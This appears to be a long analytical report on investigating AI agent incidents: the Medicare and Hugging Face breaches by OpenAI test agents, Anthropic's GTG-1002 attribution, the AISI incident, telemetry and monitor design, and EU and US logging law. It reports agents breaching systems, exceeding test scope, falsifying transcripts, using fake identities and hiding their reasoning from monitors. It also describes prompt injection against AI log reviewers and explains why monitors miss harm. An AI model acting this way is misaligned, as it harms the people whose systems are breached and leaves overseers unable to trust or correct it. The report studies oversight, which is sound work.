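OpenAI's email to Services Australia, which became public a few days after Martin's article, makes the innocent explanation less likely. It describes a way to make the server run instructions sent through the public interface, and a small test file that the model created and then read back. An open guest address would explain why the agent needed no password, but not why the server ran its instructions. Both accounts could be partly right if the agent entered through the guest address and then exploited a flaw in the server. An ordered log of the agent's requests and the server's replies would probably settle the question. When Martin wrote, neither OpenAI nor the government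 had released the agent's activity logs.

OpenAI's account of what the agent took also changed. In the email, OpenAI said its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of OpenAI's later public post, the model retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics. The correction may simply reflect evidence found in the extra weeks of review. But on 18 September, while their own log review was still under way, officials briefed a minister that there was no evidence of access to credentials, in wording that closely followed the email.

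At the October hearing, parliament learned more about the companies' searches than about the Medicare records. OpenAI is reviewing agent tests back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). A week earlier, it had said the review covered around 50 petabytes of data, which AI models were helping to read. Kwon told the committee that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training, and that this had let it warn the New South Wales government of another hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

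Anthropic told the same hearing that it had reviewed "hundreds of millions of transcripts" and found no unauthorised access to Australian government systems. This is mildly reassuring, but the strength of the evidence depends on what Anthropic searched for and how often its search misses a real case. The committee had no records of its own to check either company's account.

The government's forensic investigation could eventually provide a second account. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of the incident in November but had not published the full report, which Albanese suggested was for national security reasons.

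### GTG-1002 and evidence only the provider has

In the Medicare case, outsiders had some reason to believe the provider's attribution because the provider attributed the activity to itself. They don't have that reason when a provider attributes an attack to someone else.

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage operation that used its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) attributed the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it named GTG-1002. The operators got past the model's safeguards by splitting their attacks into small tasks and using invented personas. They targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful.

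Anthropic was in a good position to know which accounts had used Claude and what they had typed. "State-sponsored", however, is a claim about who was directing the people behind the accounts, and transcripts rarely settle that. An analyst would normally look at payment details, network addresses, working hours, choice of targets and overlaps with earlier operations. Anthropic said it had "high confidence" in its conclusion, but SC Media pointed out that the report did not explain the basis for it and that no government intelligence agency had publicly confirmed it. SC Media added that this didn't make the attribution wrong.

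Other critics wanted indicators of compromise, technical traces such as network addresses or file fingerprints that defenders can search for in their own logs. Security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that the report had none and left little room for outside validation, according to CyberScoop. A consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* made the same complaint and said there was no "attribution hint" either.

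With a list of the intruders' network addresses, a bank could have checked whether they had also connected to its systems. A match would have supported Anthropic's account of the campaign, but it wouldn't have shown that the Chinese state was responsible, since people anywhere can rent a server. To support that claim, Anthropic would have had to disclose at least the kinds of evidence it relied on.

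Anthropic said little in response to its critics at first. BleepingComputer, a security news site, asked the company for technical information and received no answer, according to a report reproduced in the AI Incident Database. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Unveils AI-Driven Online Espionage Plot, But Meta's AI Expert Disagrees* also reported that Anthropic had not yet responded to its critics.

MITRE has since added the campaign to its ATT&CK catalogue and attributes it to a "likely China nexus" group, which is more cautious than Anthropic's wording. If MITRE worked mainly from Anthropic's report, the entry adds no new evidence, and a reader who treats it as independent confirmation will be too confident in the attribution.

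A provider can have good reasons to withhold this kind of evidence. Publishing the signs it used to identify a group would help that group avoid detection next time, and account records may expose victims or innocent customers. Anthropic could instead have shown the records in confidence to an outside reviewer, much as OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research read its agents' transcripts. The reviewer could then have said publicly whether "high confidence" was justified.

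## How telemetry is used to supervise systems while they run

Nobody searched Services Australia's logs for the Medicare breach until it was too late to stop it. Supervisors use the same kinds of records to step in while an agent is still working, so they care how quickly someone acts on a record.

### From event to intervention

Supervision is a loop in which each step takes time. An event produces a record, a program or a model checks the record, a failed check raises an alert, a person decides what to do, and someone or something intervenes, for example by stopping the agent or withdrawing its payment key.

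A span is usually complete only when its step ends, so a monitor reading the refund run's spans would have detected the 4,000 only after the payment service had accepted the request. It could have stopped the next payment but not this one. To stop a payment in time, a program has to check the tool call before the harness sends it, as AEGIS does.

Checking a record is quick with a fixed rule, and slower if a language model has to read and judge it. Some harm also becomes visible only over many steps. For example, if an agent keeps asking for approval until somebody agrees, its first request looks normal.

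Human review usually adds the longest delay. An alert can wait in a queue for hours, and whoever opens it has to find the transcript, work out what the agent was doing and check whether anyone had allowed it. A company can avoid this delay by letting a program intervene automatically, but then every false alarm interrupts legitimate work. Stopping an agent also doesn't always stop the jobs it started, because a job it handed to a scheduler will run until somebody finds it.

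### Twenty-five rules and five responses

*Governance-Aware Agent Telemetry for Closed-Loop Enforcement in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Pathak and Jain, 2026) describes a prototype that checks telemetry and acts on it without waiting for a person. The prototype adds several fields to each OpenTelemetry span, including the kind of data involved, the legal jurisdiction and the chain of agents that have handled the data. A program checks each span against 25 rules and chooses one of five responses: allow, alert, flag, redirect or quarantine. Quarantine cuts the agent off from the other agents' messages, cancels its access to tools and blocks its network traffic. If two rules call for different responses, the stricter response applies.

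The response also depends on the agent's recent record. The levels run from 0 (allow) to 4 (quarantine), and the program calculates

level = min(4, base level + ⌊recent violations ÷ k⌋)

where the brackets mean rounding down. With k = 2, a violation that would normally cause an alert (level 1) causes a redirect (level 3) if the agent has four recent violations. An agent that commits more than 3k violations in a short period goes straight to quarantine, and only a person can release it.

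The system wrongly interfered with fewer legitimate operations when it could use responses milder than denial. When Pathak and Jain allowed only "allow" and "deny", the share of legitimate operations it wrongly interfered with rose from 1.1% to 8.9%, because it refused borderline cases. An early version that used one confidence threshold for every kind of operation wrongly interfered with more than 6% of legitimate operations. Separate thresholds for high-risk and low-risk operations reduced this to 0.9%.

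The main test used five agents that process orders for an online shop and handle the personal data of EU citizens. In each of ten runs, the researchers put 25 violations, such as using data without consent or sending it outside the EU, among 500 synthetic operations. The prototype prevented 98.3% of the violations. A central gateway prevented 89.4%, and a system that checked each agent separately, in the style of NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, prevented 78.8%.

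The separate checks failed when a violation involved several agents. For example, an order agent passes a European customer's data to a shipping agent, which passes it to an analytics agent in the United States. Each handover looks acceptable on its own, and only the full chain shows that the data has left the EU. But Pathak and Jain gave the chain only to their own system, so the comparison, like the test of MI9, is better evidence that the extra information helps than that the design does.

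The timing figures are also hard to reconcile with how Pathak and Jain define prevention. They count a violation as prevented if the system blocked it before the operation finished, but they measure delay from the end of a span, with a median of 8.4 milliseconds to detect a violation and 127 to intervene. A system that reacts after a step has ended can't prevent that step. The figures make sense only if an operation consists of several steps and stopping the later ones counts as prevention. That kind of prevention would not help with a payment that takes one step.

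In a second test, on 12,000 traces with naturally occurring violations, the paper reports 99.7% prevention. About 37 violations escaped, which is 0.3% of the number of traces. The 99.7% figure is therefore correct only if there was about one violation per trace. If 5% of the traces had contained one violation each, as in the synthetic test, there would have been 600 violations and the rate would have been about 94%.

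The prototype also checks for missing records. It learned the usual sequence of events for each type of agent from 8,000 traces, and it raises an alert when the sequence it receives becomes improbable. In tests, it detected 92.3% of omissions, and most of those it missed involved retries that were new to it. A simple count of events detected only 71%, because many agents are normally busy at some times and quiet at others.

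A supervisor then has to decide whether an agent may continue when its records can't be trusted. In tests with forged records, 18.4% of attempts got through when the system let unverified operations proceed, compared with 1.3% when it blocked them. Blocking reduced the service's availability by 8.2%. It would make sense for the refund company to block unverified payments but allow unverified order lookups.

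### Ten harmful actions in a million

Pathak and Jain made one operation in 20 a violation. Harmful actions are presumably much rarer in most companies, so a detector with the same error rates would have a larger share of false alarms among its alerts.

Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, of which ten are harmful. Its monitor detects 95% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others:

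```
true alarms:         10 × 0.95   =     9.5
false alarms:   999,990 × 0.001  ≈ 1,000
```

Fewer than one alert in 100 is real. If a reviewer needs five minutes to check each alert, checking the day's alerts takes 84 hours, which is more work than ten people can do in a working day.

The next table shows how much the results depend on how often harm occurs. The last two rows use the prototype's figures of 98.3% and 0.9% and treat prevention as detection.

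| Monitor | Harmful actions per million | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% detection, 0.1% false alarms | 10 | 9.5 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Prototype, with harm as common as in its test | 50,000 | 49,150 | 8,550 | 85% |
| Prototype, with rare harm | 10 | 9.8 | 9,000 | 0.1% |

A reviewer working under the conditions in the second row would come to trust the alerts, while one working under those in the third would soon stop reading them, even though the monitor is the same.

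Raising the detection rate from 95% to 100% would do little about this, because it would catch only one more harmful action every two days. Halving the false-alarm rate would remove 500 false alerts every day. For half of the alerts to be real, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one legitimate action in 100,000.

The monitor is still useful. It narrows a million actions to about 1,010 for review, and a flagged action is roughly a thousand times more likely to be harmful than one picked at random. An alert is therefore enough to justify having a person look at the action, but it is weak evidence for accusing anyone. If the company quarantined an agent after every alert, it would be wrong about 1,000 times a day.

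### Grouping and ranking alerts

Even without a better monitor, a company can reduce the work by grouping alerts with the same cause. If a nightly billing job sets off 600 of the 1,000 false alarms, a reviewer can examine the job once and close all 600. But she might also close an alert about a harmful action that resembles the billing job.

Grouping alerts by agent run can help more, because an agent that misbehaves tends to do so repeatedly. Suppose the million actions come from 10,000 runs of 100 actions each, and all ten harmful actions belong to one run. That run will produce nine or ten alerts. If the false alarms fall at random, about 950 runs will have at least one false alarm, but only one or two will have three or more. A reviewer who starts with the runs that have at least three alerts will have two or three to read, including the harmful one.

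In practice, false alarms aren't randomly distributed. An unusual but legitimate task can trigger the same rule twenty times, so the reviewer's list would be longer. This method also ranks a run with a single harmful action, such as one refund of 4,000, near the bottom.

Ranking alerts by possible damage would move that refund up the list. If reviewers have time for 100 of the 1,010 alerts and choose at random, they will see about one harmful action, whereas ranking by payment size could put eight in the first 100. But the record has to contain the information used for ranking, and OpenTelemetry's default trace doesn't include payment amounts. Neither grouping nor ranking can recover a harmful action that the monitor never flagged.

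### The chain of thought as evidence

Reviewers often want to know why an agent did something, and action records seldom show this. A trace might show that the refund agent looked up the order twice before paying, while its chain of thought might show that it had noticed two different amounts and picked one. The model also writes its chain of thought before it acts, so a monitor can sometimes raise an alert before any harm occurs. In late 2025, OpenAI reported that across 13 evaluations in 24 environments, monitoring a model's reasoning was far more effective than monitoring its outputs alone.

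A chain of thought is text the model produces, not a record of the computation that leads to the action. It can leave out something that influenced the model, or give a respectable reason for an action the model would have taken anyway. Training can make the text less faithful to that computation, as it did when Baker and colleagues penalised models for "bad thoughts" in 2025.

What an agent writes can be strong evidence of misconduct, but the absence of suspicious text is only weak evidence of innocence. For example, if an agent writes that it will fake a test result and then does so, few innocent explanations fit.

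The absence of suspicious text became even weaker evidence with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, has more control over its own chain of thought and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. The news site Forkast reports that the score for chain-of-thought control rose from 16.1% for Sol to 60.9% for Astra. Gizmodo quotes a passage of the system card saying that, in one evaluation, telling the model a monitor was present could make it shorten its reasoning disproportionately. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card's description of the overall change as a "substantial decrease".

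OpenAI says its evidence of Astra evading monitors comes largely from tests in which the model was told to do so, and that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. Both claims can be true, since a model that can hide its reasoning may not do so in ordinary work. But the second claim is harder to establish when the chain of thought reveals less. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. If the flags depended partly on the chain of thought, some of the drop could be because Astra leaves more out of its written reasoning, not because it misbehaves less.

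OpenAI acknowledged a similar problem on 9 September, six days after the release, when it revised the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The revised card emphasises that it measures "metagaming", a model's reasoning about how it will be graded or monitored, only when the model writes that reasoning down. It also warns that a lack of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. Both are cautions about the existing results, not new measurements of how well monitors can read Astra.

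The less a chain of thought reveals, the more a supervisor needs records made outside the model, such as network logs. OpenAI likewise says the results show the importance of auditing techniques that use evidence other than the chain of thought.

### OpenAI's hindsight test

OpenAI still relies heavily on reading chains of thought. Before the Hugging Face attack, it monitored them mostly in internal coding work, not in research workloads such as ExploitGym. In its August report, OpenAI claims that the monitoring system it has since deployed would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

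According to the timeline in the same report, agents first read files on a Hugging Face server at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, so the page would have gone out before 04:38 on 10 July. That was five hours before an agent found the 14 leaked Hugging Face credentials, which might have been enough time to stop the runs. But agents had already run code in the outside sandbox at Modal at 08:30 on 9 July, and "more than a day" is too imprecise to show whether the page would have come before that.

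Under OpenAI's new procedure, the system should notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of surfacing concerning activity. For the most severe alerts, it pages them at any hour, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Together, these steps could take an hour, plus the time the monitor takes to detect the problem. OpenAI is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody responds.

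Pausing when in doubt is a sensible default. Alerting people earlier would have helped only if they had decided to stop the run, which the responders of 27 June saw no need to do.

The claim about the page is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. It is weaker evidence that the system would catch the next incident, because OpenAI already knew what had happened when it made the claim. OpenAI says it used hindsight to make its retrospective reviews better at finding this kind of behaviour, and the deployed monitor may have benefited from the same work. The report also gives no false-alarm rate, so outsiders can't tell whether the page would have been the only one that night or one of 500.

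Shortly before it released Astra, OpenAI cited its own retrospective testing and said it believed that the production safeguards it had at the time would have prevented the incident. But it had run ExploitGym without those safeguards to measure what the models could do, so its claim is of little help in supervising such tests.

An outside evaluator could check the claim about monitoring by mixing the July transcripts with thousands of ordinary ones, running the monitor on all of them, and counting the misses and false alarms. So far only OpenAI has tested this, and it has an interest in showing that it has fixed the problem.

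### Three days to notice, one hour to stop

In an incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) the same month, an alert did lead staff to stop the agents. AISI was testing seven models on simulated networks, over 122 runs. According to its *Incident Report*, security monitoring detected on the morning of 28 July that data was leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Within minutes, the evaluation team began reviewing the agent's actions. They found that it had proposed malicious code to a real open-source project. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had ended all the runs and isolated the machines.

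The network alert showed staff where to look, but they needed the agent's activity records to learn about the code and the fake identities the agent had used to press for approval. AISI then searched all 122 runs with automated scans and expert reading, and found 19 actions outside the scope of the test in ten of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

One hour is a good response time, but the behaviour had begun on 25 July, so the earliest actions went unnoticed for about three days. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so a connection to an outside website was not suspicious in itself. AISI also had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the maintainer the agent had targeted rejected the code, and that AISI found no evidence of harm to anyone. AISI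 acknowledges that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

AISI now plans to monitor evaluations live so that it can flag or block out-of-scope actions. The current account of the incident is AISI's own, but it intends to have METR review the incident.

At both AISI and OpenAI, staff found the problem through an alert about network or account activity, then used the agents' transcripts to help understand it. A fairly crude external record can therefore be enough to start an investigation. These cases don't show that transcripts are worse for detection, because neither organisation was systematically reading them live in these tests.

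### When an AI system reads the records

People can't read a million actions a day, so an AI system often has to read the records first. AI reviewers make mistakes, as those that read the Hugging Face transcripts did. Outsiders can also mislead them through text that ends up in the telemetry, such as a customer's complaint, a web page or an error message that repeats what a visitor typed. If a complaint includes the sentence "mark this run as normal", a human reviewer will find it odd, but a language model may treat it as an instruction and close the alert.

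In *Agent-Native Telemetry*, He and Yu (2026) measured this risk with AI agents that diagnose faults in online services. They placed 50 misleading instructions in web requests and error messages. An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed 39 of them when it read plain-text logs, 31 when it read OpenTelemetry records, and none when it read records in He and Yu's proposed format.

The format separates facts from free text. A record has fixed fields, such as the name of a service, its old state and its new state, with no room for a paragraph of instructions. The system stores error messages and other free text elsewhere and includes only a reference and a hash for that text in the record. A reader that needs the text can request it and receives it labeled as untrusted.

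The trials tested the separation more than the labels, because the agent opened the outside text in only two of the 50. Supervisors of AI agents would have to open such text much more often, because He and Yu designed the format for records of servers and software, where a change of state usually contains the important facts. In the refund case, a reviewer may need to read the complaint to learn what the customer asked for.

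Claude 3.5 Sonnet is also a 2024 model, and newer models are harder to mislead. OpenAI reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks in its own tests with instructions hidden in outside content, up from 96.23%. About one attack in 480 still succeeded, and an outsider may be able to send a monitor unlimited messages.

The format also marks what the system did not observe. When a search of an ordinary log finds no errors, there may have been none, or the records may never have arrived. He and Yu therefore label every search result as complete, truncated, tampered or gap. A result counts as complete only if the signatures are valid, the hash chain is unbroken, no sequence number is missing and the last number matches a checkpoint stored outside the log. Each system also lists its known blind spots, and the results show where a chain of dependencies leads into parts that the system doesn't observe.

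The researchers tested the labels by asking agents whether a healthy service had failed while a neighbouring one was having problems. With conventional records, the agents wrongly suspected the healthy service in 26.7% of cases. With the new format, they were right in all 60 cases. In another 30 trials, the researchers deliberately dropped records, and the system labelled 28 results as gaps and two as truncated. A supervisor who sees either label knows not to treat an empty result as evidence that nothing went wrong.

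However, "complete" here means only that every record the recording software produced and the collector accepted is still there. He and Yu assume that the recording software, its keys and the collector are trustworthy, which is a risky assumption if the agent under supervision can take over the machine that runs them. Like an outside witness's fingerprint, the label doesn't cover events that the software was never built to record. A search for those events will return nothing and still be labeled "complete" unless somebody has declared that the software doesn't record them.

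## Who must keep the records and who may read them

The refund company could delete its agent's transcripts without breaking the EU AI Act, though bookkeeping rules will make it keep a record of the payment. The Act's logging duties cover only "high-risk" systems, and an agent that issues refunds is not one. Systems are high-risk either because of a use listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, credit assessment or policing, or because they are part of a product already covered by EU safety law, such as a medical device.

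Test agents like those that attacked Hugging Face would also tend to fall outside these duties, because the Act generally exempts research and testing done before a system goes on the market. Article 55 separately requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to document and report serious incidents, but it doesn't list the logs they must keep.

### What the EU AI Act requires of high-risk systems

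According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, a high-risk system must technically allow for the automatic recording of events over its lifetime. The log must help people notice when the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, and it must support the provider's monitoring after the sale and the operator's monitoring during use. For most systems the Act does not specify which fields to log, so two vendors of hiring software could both claim to comply even if only one logs why the software rejected each applicant.

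The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that compares passers-by with a police watchlist. The system's log must include at least the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data behind each match, and the identity of the people who verified the results. An auditor could use this log to investigate a false match, but not to find wanted people the system missed, because the required minimum doesn't include images that matched nobody. Keeping those images would mean storing the face of everyone who walked past.

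According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, an operator must keep logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. Article 19 sets the same minimum for providers. Both duties apply only to logs under the party's control. If a bank uses credit-scoring software that runs entirely on the vendor's servers, the duty may fall only on the vendor, because the bank may not control any logs.

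None of these articles requires tamper evidence, so a company can comply with an ordinary text file that its administrator can edit. Article 15, on cybersecurity, requires high-risk systems to resist unauthorised outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance. That might cover an intruder who switches off logging, but a company that rewrites its own log isn't an outsider. The Act also allows fines for giving authorities incorrect information, but without a witness's fingerprint or another party's records, an authority may have no way to tell that the information is incorrect.

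Under Article 21, as reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 21 AI Act Cooperation with competent authorities*, a provider must give an authority access to its logs on a reasoned request, again only if the provider controls them. According to the European Commission's *Article 74* page, authorities also get full access to the provider's documentation and to the data sets used for training, validation and testing. An authority can get the source code only if it needs it to judge whether the system conforms to the Act, and only after it has exhausted other tests and audits or found them insufficient. If a harness drops decimal points, for example, an authority would probably have to work through the logs and documents before it could read the faulty line of code.

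These articles give a person harmed by the system no comparable right to the logs. Data protection law lets her request a copy of her own personal data, which might include her part of a transcript but probably not the fields that show which component failed.

### Reporting an incident without spoiling the evidence

An operator that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The provider has to make a formal report. The deadlines on the European Commission's *Article 73* page run from the day the provider or, where applicable, the operator becomes aware of the incident:

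| Incident | Latest report |
|---|---|
| Most serious incidents | 15 days |
| A death that the system may have caused | 10 days |
| A widespread infringement, or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |

The provider can send an incomplete report first and complete it later, which is useful because reconstructing an agent's actions can take more than two weeks. OpenAI's security team had documented the Medicare breach by 12 August 2026. A 15-day limit starting then would have required a first report by 27 August, two weeks before the company emailed the Australian government. The Act didn't apply to that case, and the breach might not have counted as a "serious incident" under it.

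After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay and take corrective action. Before it has told the authorities, its investigation must not alter the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. The Commission's draft guidance repeats this prohibition, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins.

The rule is sensible, but it protects less than an investigator would like, because the provider only has to inform the authorities, not wait for their permission. A routine weekly update also isn't obviously an "investigation", so a company might replace the faulty version of its harness without breaking the rule, and nobody could then replay the original call. Article 73 doesn't pause the six-month retention period for the logs either, so a careful authority would ask for copies in its first letter.

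### Postponed duties and unfinished standards

Most of these duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending law, the AI Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July, according to the National Law Review. The law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in regulated products. The logging requirement follows the same timetable, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* confirms.

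The delay gives standards bodies time to specify what Article 12 leaves open. CEN, a European standards body, covers logging in prEN 18229-1, the first part of its *AI trustworthiness framework*. The draft went out for comment on 28 May 2026, and CEN plans to publish the standard on 30 May 2027, about six months before the first of the postponed duties takes effect. VDE, a German engineering association, says the standard is intended to be harmonised under the Act. Once the EU cites a harmonised standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a company following it meets the corresponding legal requirements.

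The draft defines several terms in ways that affect what a log can prove. It defines "integrity" as accuracy and completeness, following an older security standard. Most descriptions of tamper-evident logs use the word to mean that records have not changed, so a buyer who reads that a product "protects log integrity" should ask which meaning the vendor intends. The draft also counts an expected change that doesn't occur as an "event". If the refund company designed its log around this definition, a payment without approval would produce an entry for the missing approval instead of leaving an unnoticed gap.

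If a hazardous situation could cause irreversible harm, the draft also requires the provider to ensure that records are kept long enough for someone to identify the harm and attribute it. This is a better test than a fixed six months, because some harms take years to appear. But "harm" here means damage to health or interference with fundamental rights. Property damage counts only if it can lead to one of those, so the rule would not help a company that lost 3,600 to a decimal-point error.

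The draft explains traceability under Article 12 as being able to reconstruct enough from the logs to verify that the system was operating like the version placed on the market and within its intended purpose. An authority could verify both and still not know whether a model, a harness or a worker caused a particular error. The draft also does not aim to settle who should bear a loss.

The draft relies partly on an international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, which describes common logging capabilities and a model for the information in a log. On 5 June, Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture* that the international standard had just reached the final-draft stage and that neither standard was finished.

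### State laws in the United States

American state laws on the most capable models focus on incidents and published safety plans, and let developers decide what to log. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They can redact trade secrets from it, but must keep the unredacted information for five years. The law does not require developers to keep agents' transcripts or have them independently audited.

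The definition of an incident is narrow. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A model's deception of its developer can also count, but only if it subverts the developer's controls or monitoring, happens outside a test designed to provoke it, and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents falsified transcripts during a hacking test, so lawyers could argue either way about whether the Hugging Face attack counts.

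New York's RAISE Act sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours after a developer determines that an incident has occurred. Governor Kathy Hochul's office announced in December 2025 that the act would take effect on 1 January 2027 and create an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

After the Hugging Face attack, Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic member of Congress, told The Indian Express that he couldn't be sure the incident was unprecedented because reporting was "still voluntary". In California, reporting is voluntary only for incidents that fall outside the state's definition of a reportable incident. An incident report is the developer's own summary, and the recipient has little to check it against unless it can demand the underlying transcripts.

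### Retention in practice

The model company's copy is often the only full record of a customer's agent that the customer can't edit, but the company may not keep it for long. In 2025 OpenAI usually removed deleted chats and business customers' API traffic (text sent to a model by another program) within 30 days. It also offered some business customers zero retention, which meant it didn't store their text after answering.

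The next table compares two retention periods with delays from cases already described. It assumes that the relevant party made the record and kept it for exactly the retention period.

| Case | Delay before someone needed the record | Kept for 30 days | Kept for six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wrong refund | Three weeks | Available | Available |
| The Medicare breach, until Services Australia read OpenAI's email | 84 days | Gone | Available |
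| OpenAI agents' activity in March 2026, until Asymmetric Security's report in October | About seven months | Gone | Gone |
| The Microsoft signing key, if the theft took place in 2021 | About two years | Gone | Gone |

Keeping agent logs for six months would be a real improvement on 30 days, but neither period is long enough when an intrusion goes unnoticed for a year. An operator can cheaply improve its chances of still having the logs it needs by copying those of any run with a large payment, a complaint or a security alert before they expire.

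An operator of a high-risk system must keep the logs it controls even if it has a zero-retention contract with its model provider. But the contract removes the provider's copy, which someone investigating the refund would need to tell a model error from a harness error. Such contracts make sense for hospitals and law firms with secrets to protect. A company that chooses one for an agent with access to money should have another outside party keep a copy of the logs, or at least a fingerprint of them.

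Providers seem to keep records of their own research runs for much longer. OpenAI's review of its agents' behaviour, for example, reached back to November 2025. Customers have privacy interests that a test agent doesn't, which can justify deleting their text after a month while keeping test transcripts for a year. But this difference means that a provider can investigate its own agents far more thoroughly than anyone can investigate a customer's.

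A retention rule also can't preserve a record that was never created. Brandy Wityak, an investigator, told Help Net Security that some clients had not been logging certain events, though they believed they were. A company can find such gaps before an incident by running a harmless test transaction and checking whether it can retrieve every record that should exist. If the data never left an employee's computer, the evidence may exist only in its memory, and anything the employee does next can overwrite it, so Wityak's first step is to secure that computer.

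### Data minimisation and the right to erasure

Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, a company may process only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose, a principle called data minimisation. The company must delete or anonymise the data once it no longer needs them for that purpose, and in some circumstances people can ask it to erase data about them sooner.

The right to erasure has exceptions for data that a company must keep by law or needs for a legal claim. The German data protection blog datenschutz notizen calls the AI Act's six-month minimum a "legal baseline" for retention schedules. If a rejected job applicant asks an employer to erase its hiring software's log in the second month, the employer can cite Article 26 of the Act as grounds for refusing. After six months, it needs another reason to keep the log.

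The two laws are slightly circular here, because the GDPR allows for legal duties to keep data, while the AI Act's minimum does not apply if data protection law provides otherwise. The sensible reading is that the six-month minimum applies unless a specific rule requires earlier deletion. The refund company has no such minimum to rely on. It can keep the disputed transcript until the dispute ends, but it would struggle to justify keeping every customer's complaint for ten years in case one of them sues.

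Data protection law can also be a reason to keep logs. Wityak says that after an incident, regulators applying the UK and EU versions of the GDPR ask whether the company had technical and organisational measures appropriate to the risk. A company without logs of outgoing data will find it hard to show that its measures worked or to determine how many people it needs to notify.

### Fingerprints and restricted copies

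A company can better satisfy both demands by keeping some parts of a record longer than others. The amount, the order number and the approval settle most refund disputes and reveal little about the customer, but the complaint may mention an illness or a divorce. The company could keep the first three for as long as anyone can bring a claim and delete the complaint after a few months.

Even if the company keeps only a hash of sensitive text, someone may be able to recover the text by guessing. If the company stores a plain hash of a five-digit order number, an employee could hash all 100,000 possibilities in a few seconds and see which one matches. The company can prevent this by adding a long random value to each text before hashing it and storing that value with the text. After it erases both the text and the value, the hash stays in the log and the later links of the chain still match,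 but nobody can feasibly guess the text.

If an operator erases a customer's complaint and the customer later sues, the remaining hash can confirm a copy of the complaint only if someone also kept the random value. The operator therefore has to decide before any dispute which texts it can do without.

A company can encrypt the text it needs to keep and give the key to someone outside the team that runs the agent, such as its lawyers or an outside custodian. Requiring two people to open a file, and logging each time they do, makes casual reading harder. If each transcript has its own key, the company can also erase a transcript by destroying its key, even in write-once storage, as long as nobody kept a copy of the key.

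### The order to preserve ChatGPT logs

A court can override a provider's deletion schedule. The New York Times and other publishers, who were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, wanted evidence of ChatGPT reproducing their articles and worried that users were deleting it. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve, until further notice, all output logs that it would otherwise delete, including chats that users had deleted themselves.

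OpenAI objected that the order made it break its privacy promises to people with no part in the lawsuit. District Judge Sidney Stein left the order in place in June. OpenAI said it put the preserved data in a separate store that only a small legal and security team could access. It also said the order didn't affect business customers with zero-retention arrangements, because it stored none of their text.

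OpenAI's general duty to keep the logs ended on 26 September 2025, after about four and a half months, though it still had to retain what it had already set aside. The parties then argued over access to the logs. In November, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million de-identified conversations, and Judge Stein upheld the order in January 2026.

The main lesson for investigators of AI agents is that a preservation order saves only what still exists when it arrives. This one reached OpenAI more than a year after the suit began. It was also much broader than most agent disputes would need. In the dispute over the wrong refund, a court could order the provider to preserve only run 8f21. The parties would need to know which run they want, which is another reason to store trace IDs with payments.

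De-identification also protects people less in conversations than in tables. A program can remove names and telephone numbers, but a user who describes her job, her town and her lawsuit may still be recognisable.

### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to examine the Hugging Face attack. Nobody had ordered it to do so, and the parties set the terms by agreement. OpenAI chose the dates in scope, 26 June to 13 July, and the engagement covered seven questions about the agents' behaviour. It did not cover how that behaviour arose in training, how far the agents had compromised OpenAI's own systems, or whether the planned fixes would work.

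The three investigators could read the agents' logs only at OpenAI's offices, according to The Indian Express. They had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure, but they could ask for more data, and OpenAI supplied it on several occasions. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment beyond computing credits for the analysis.

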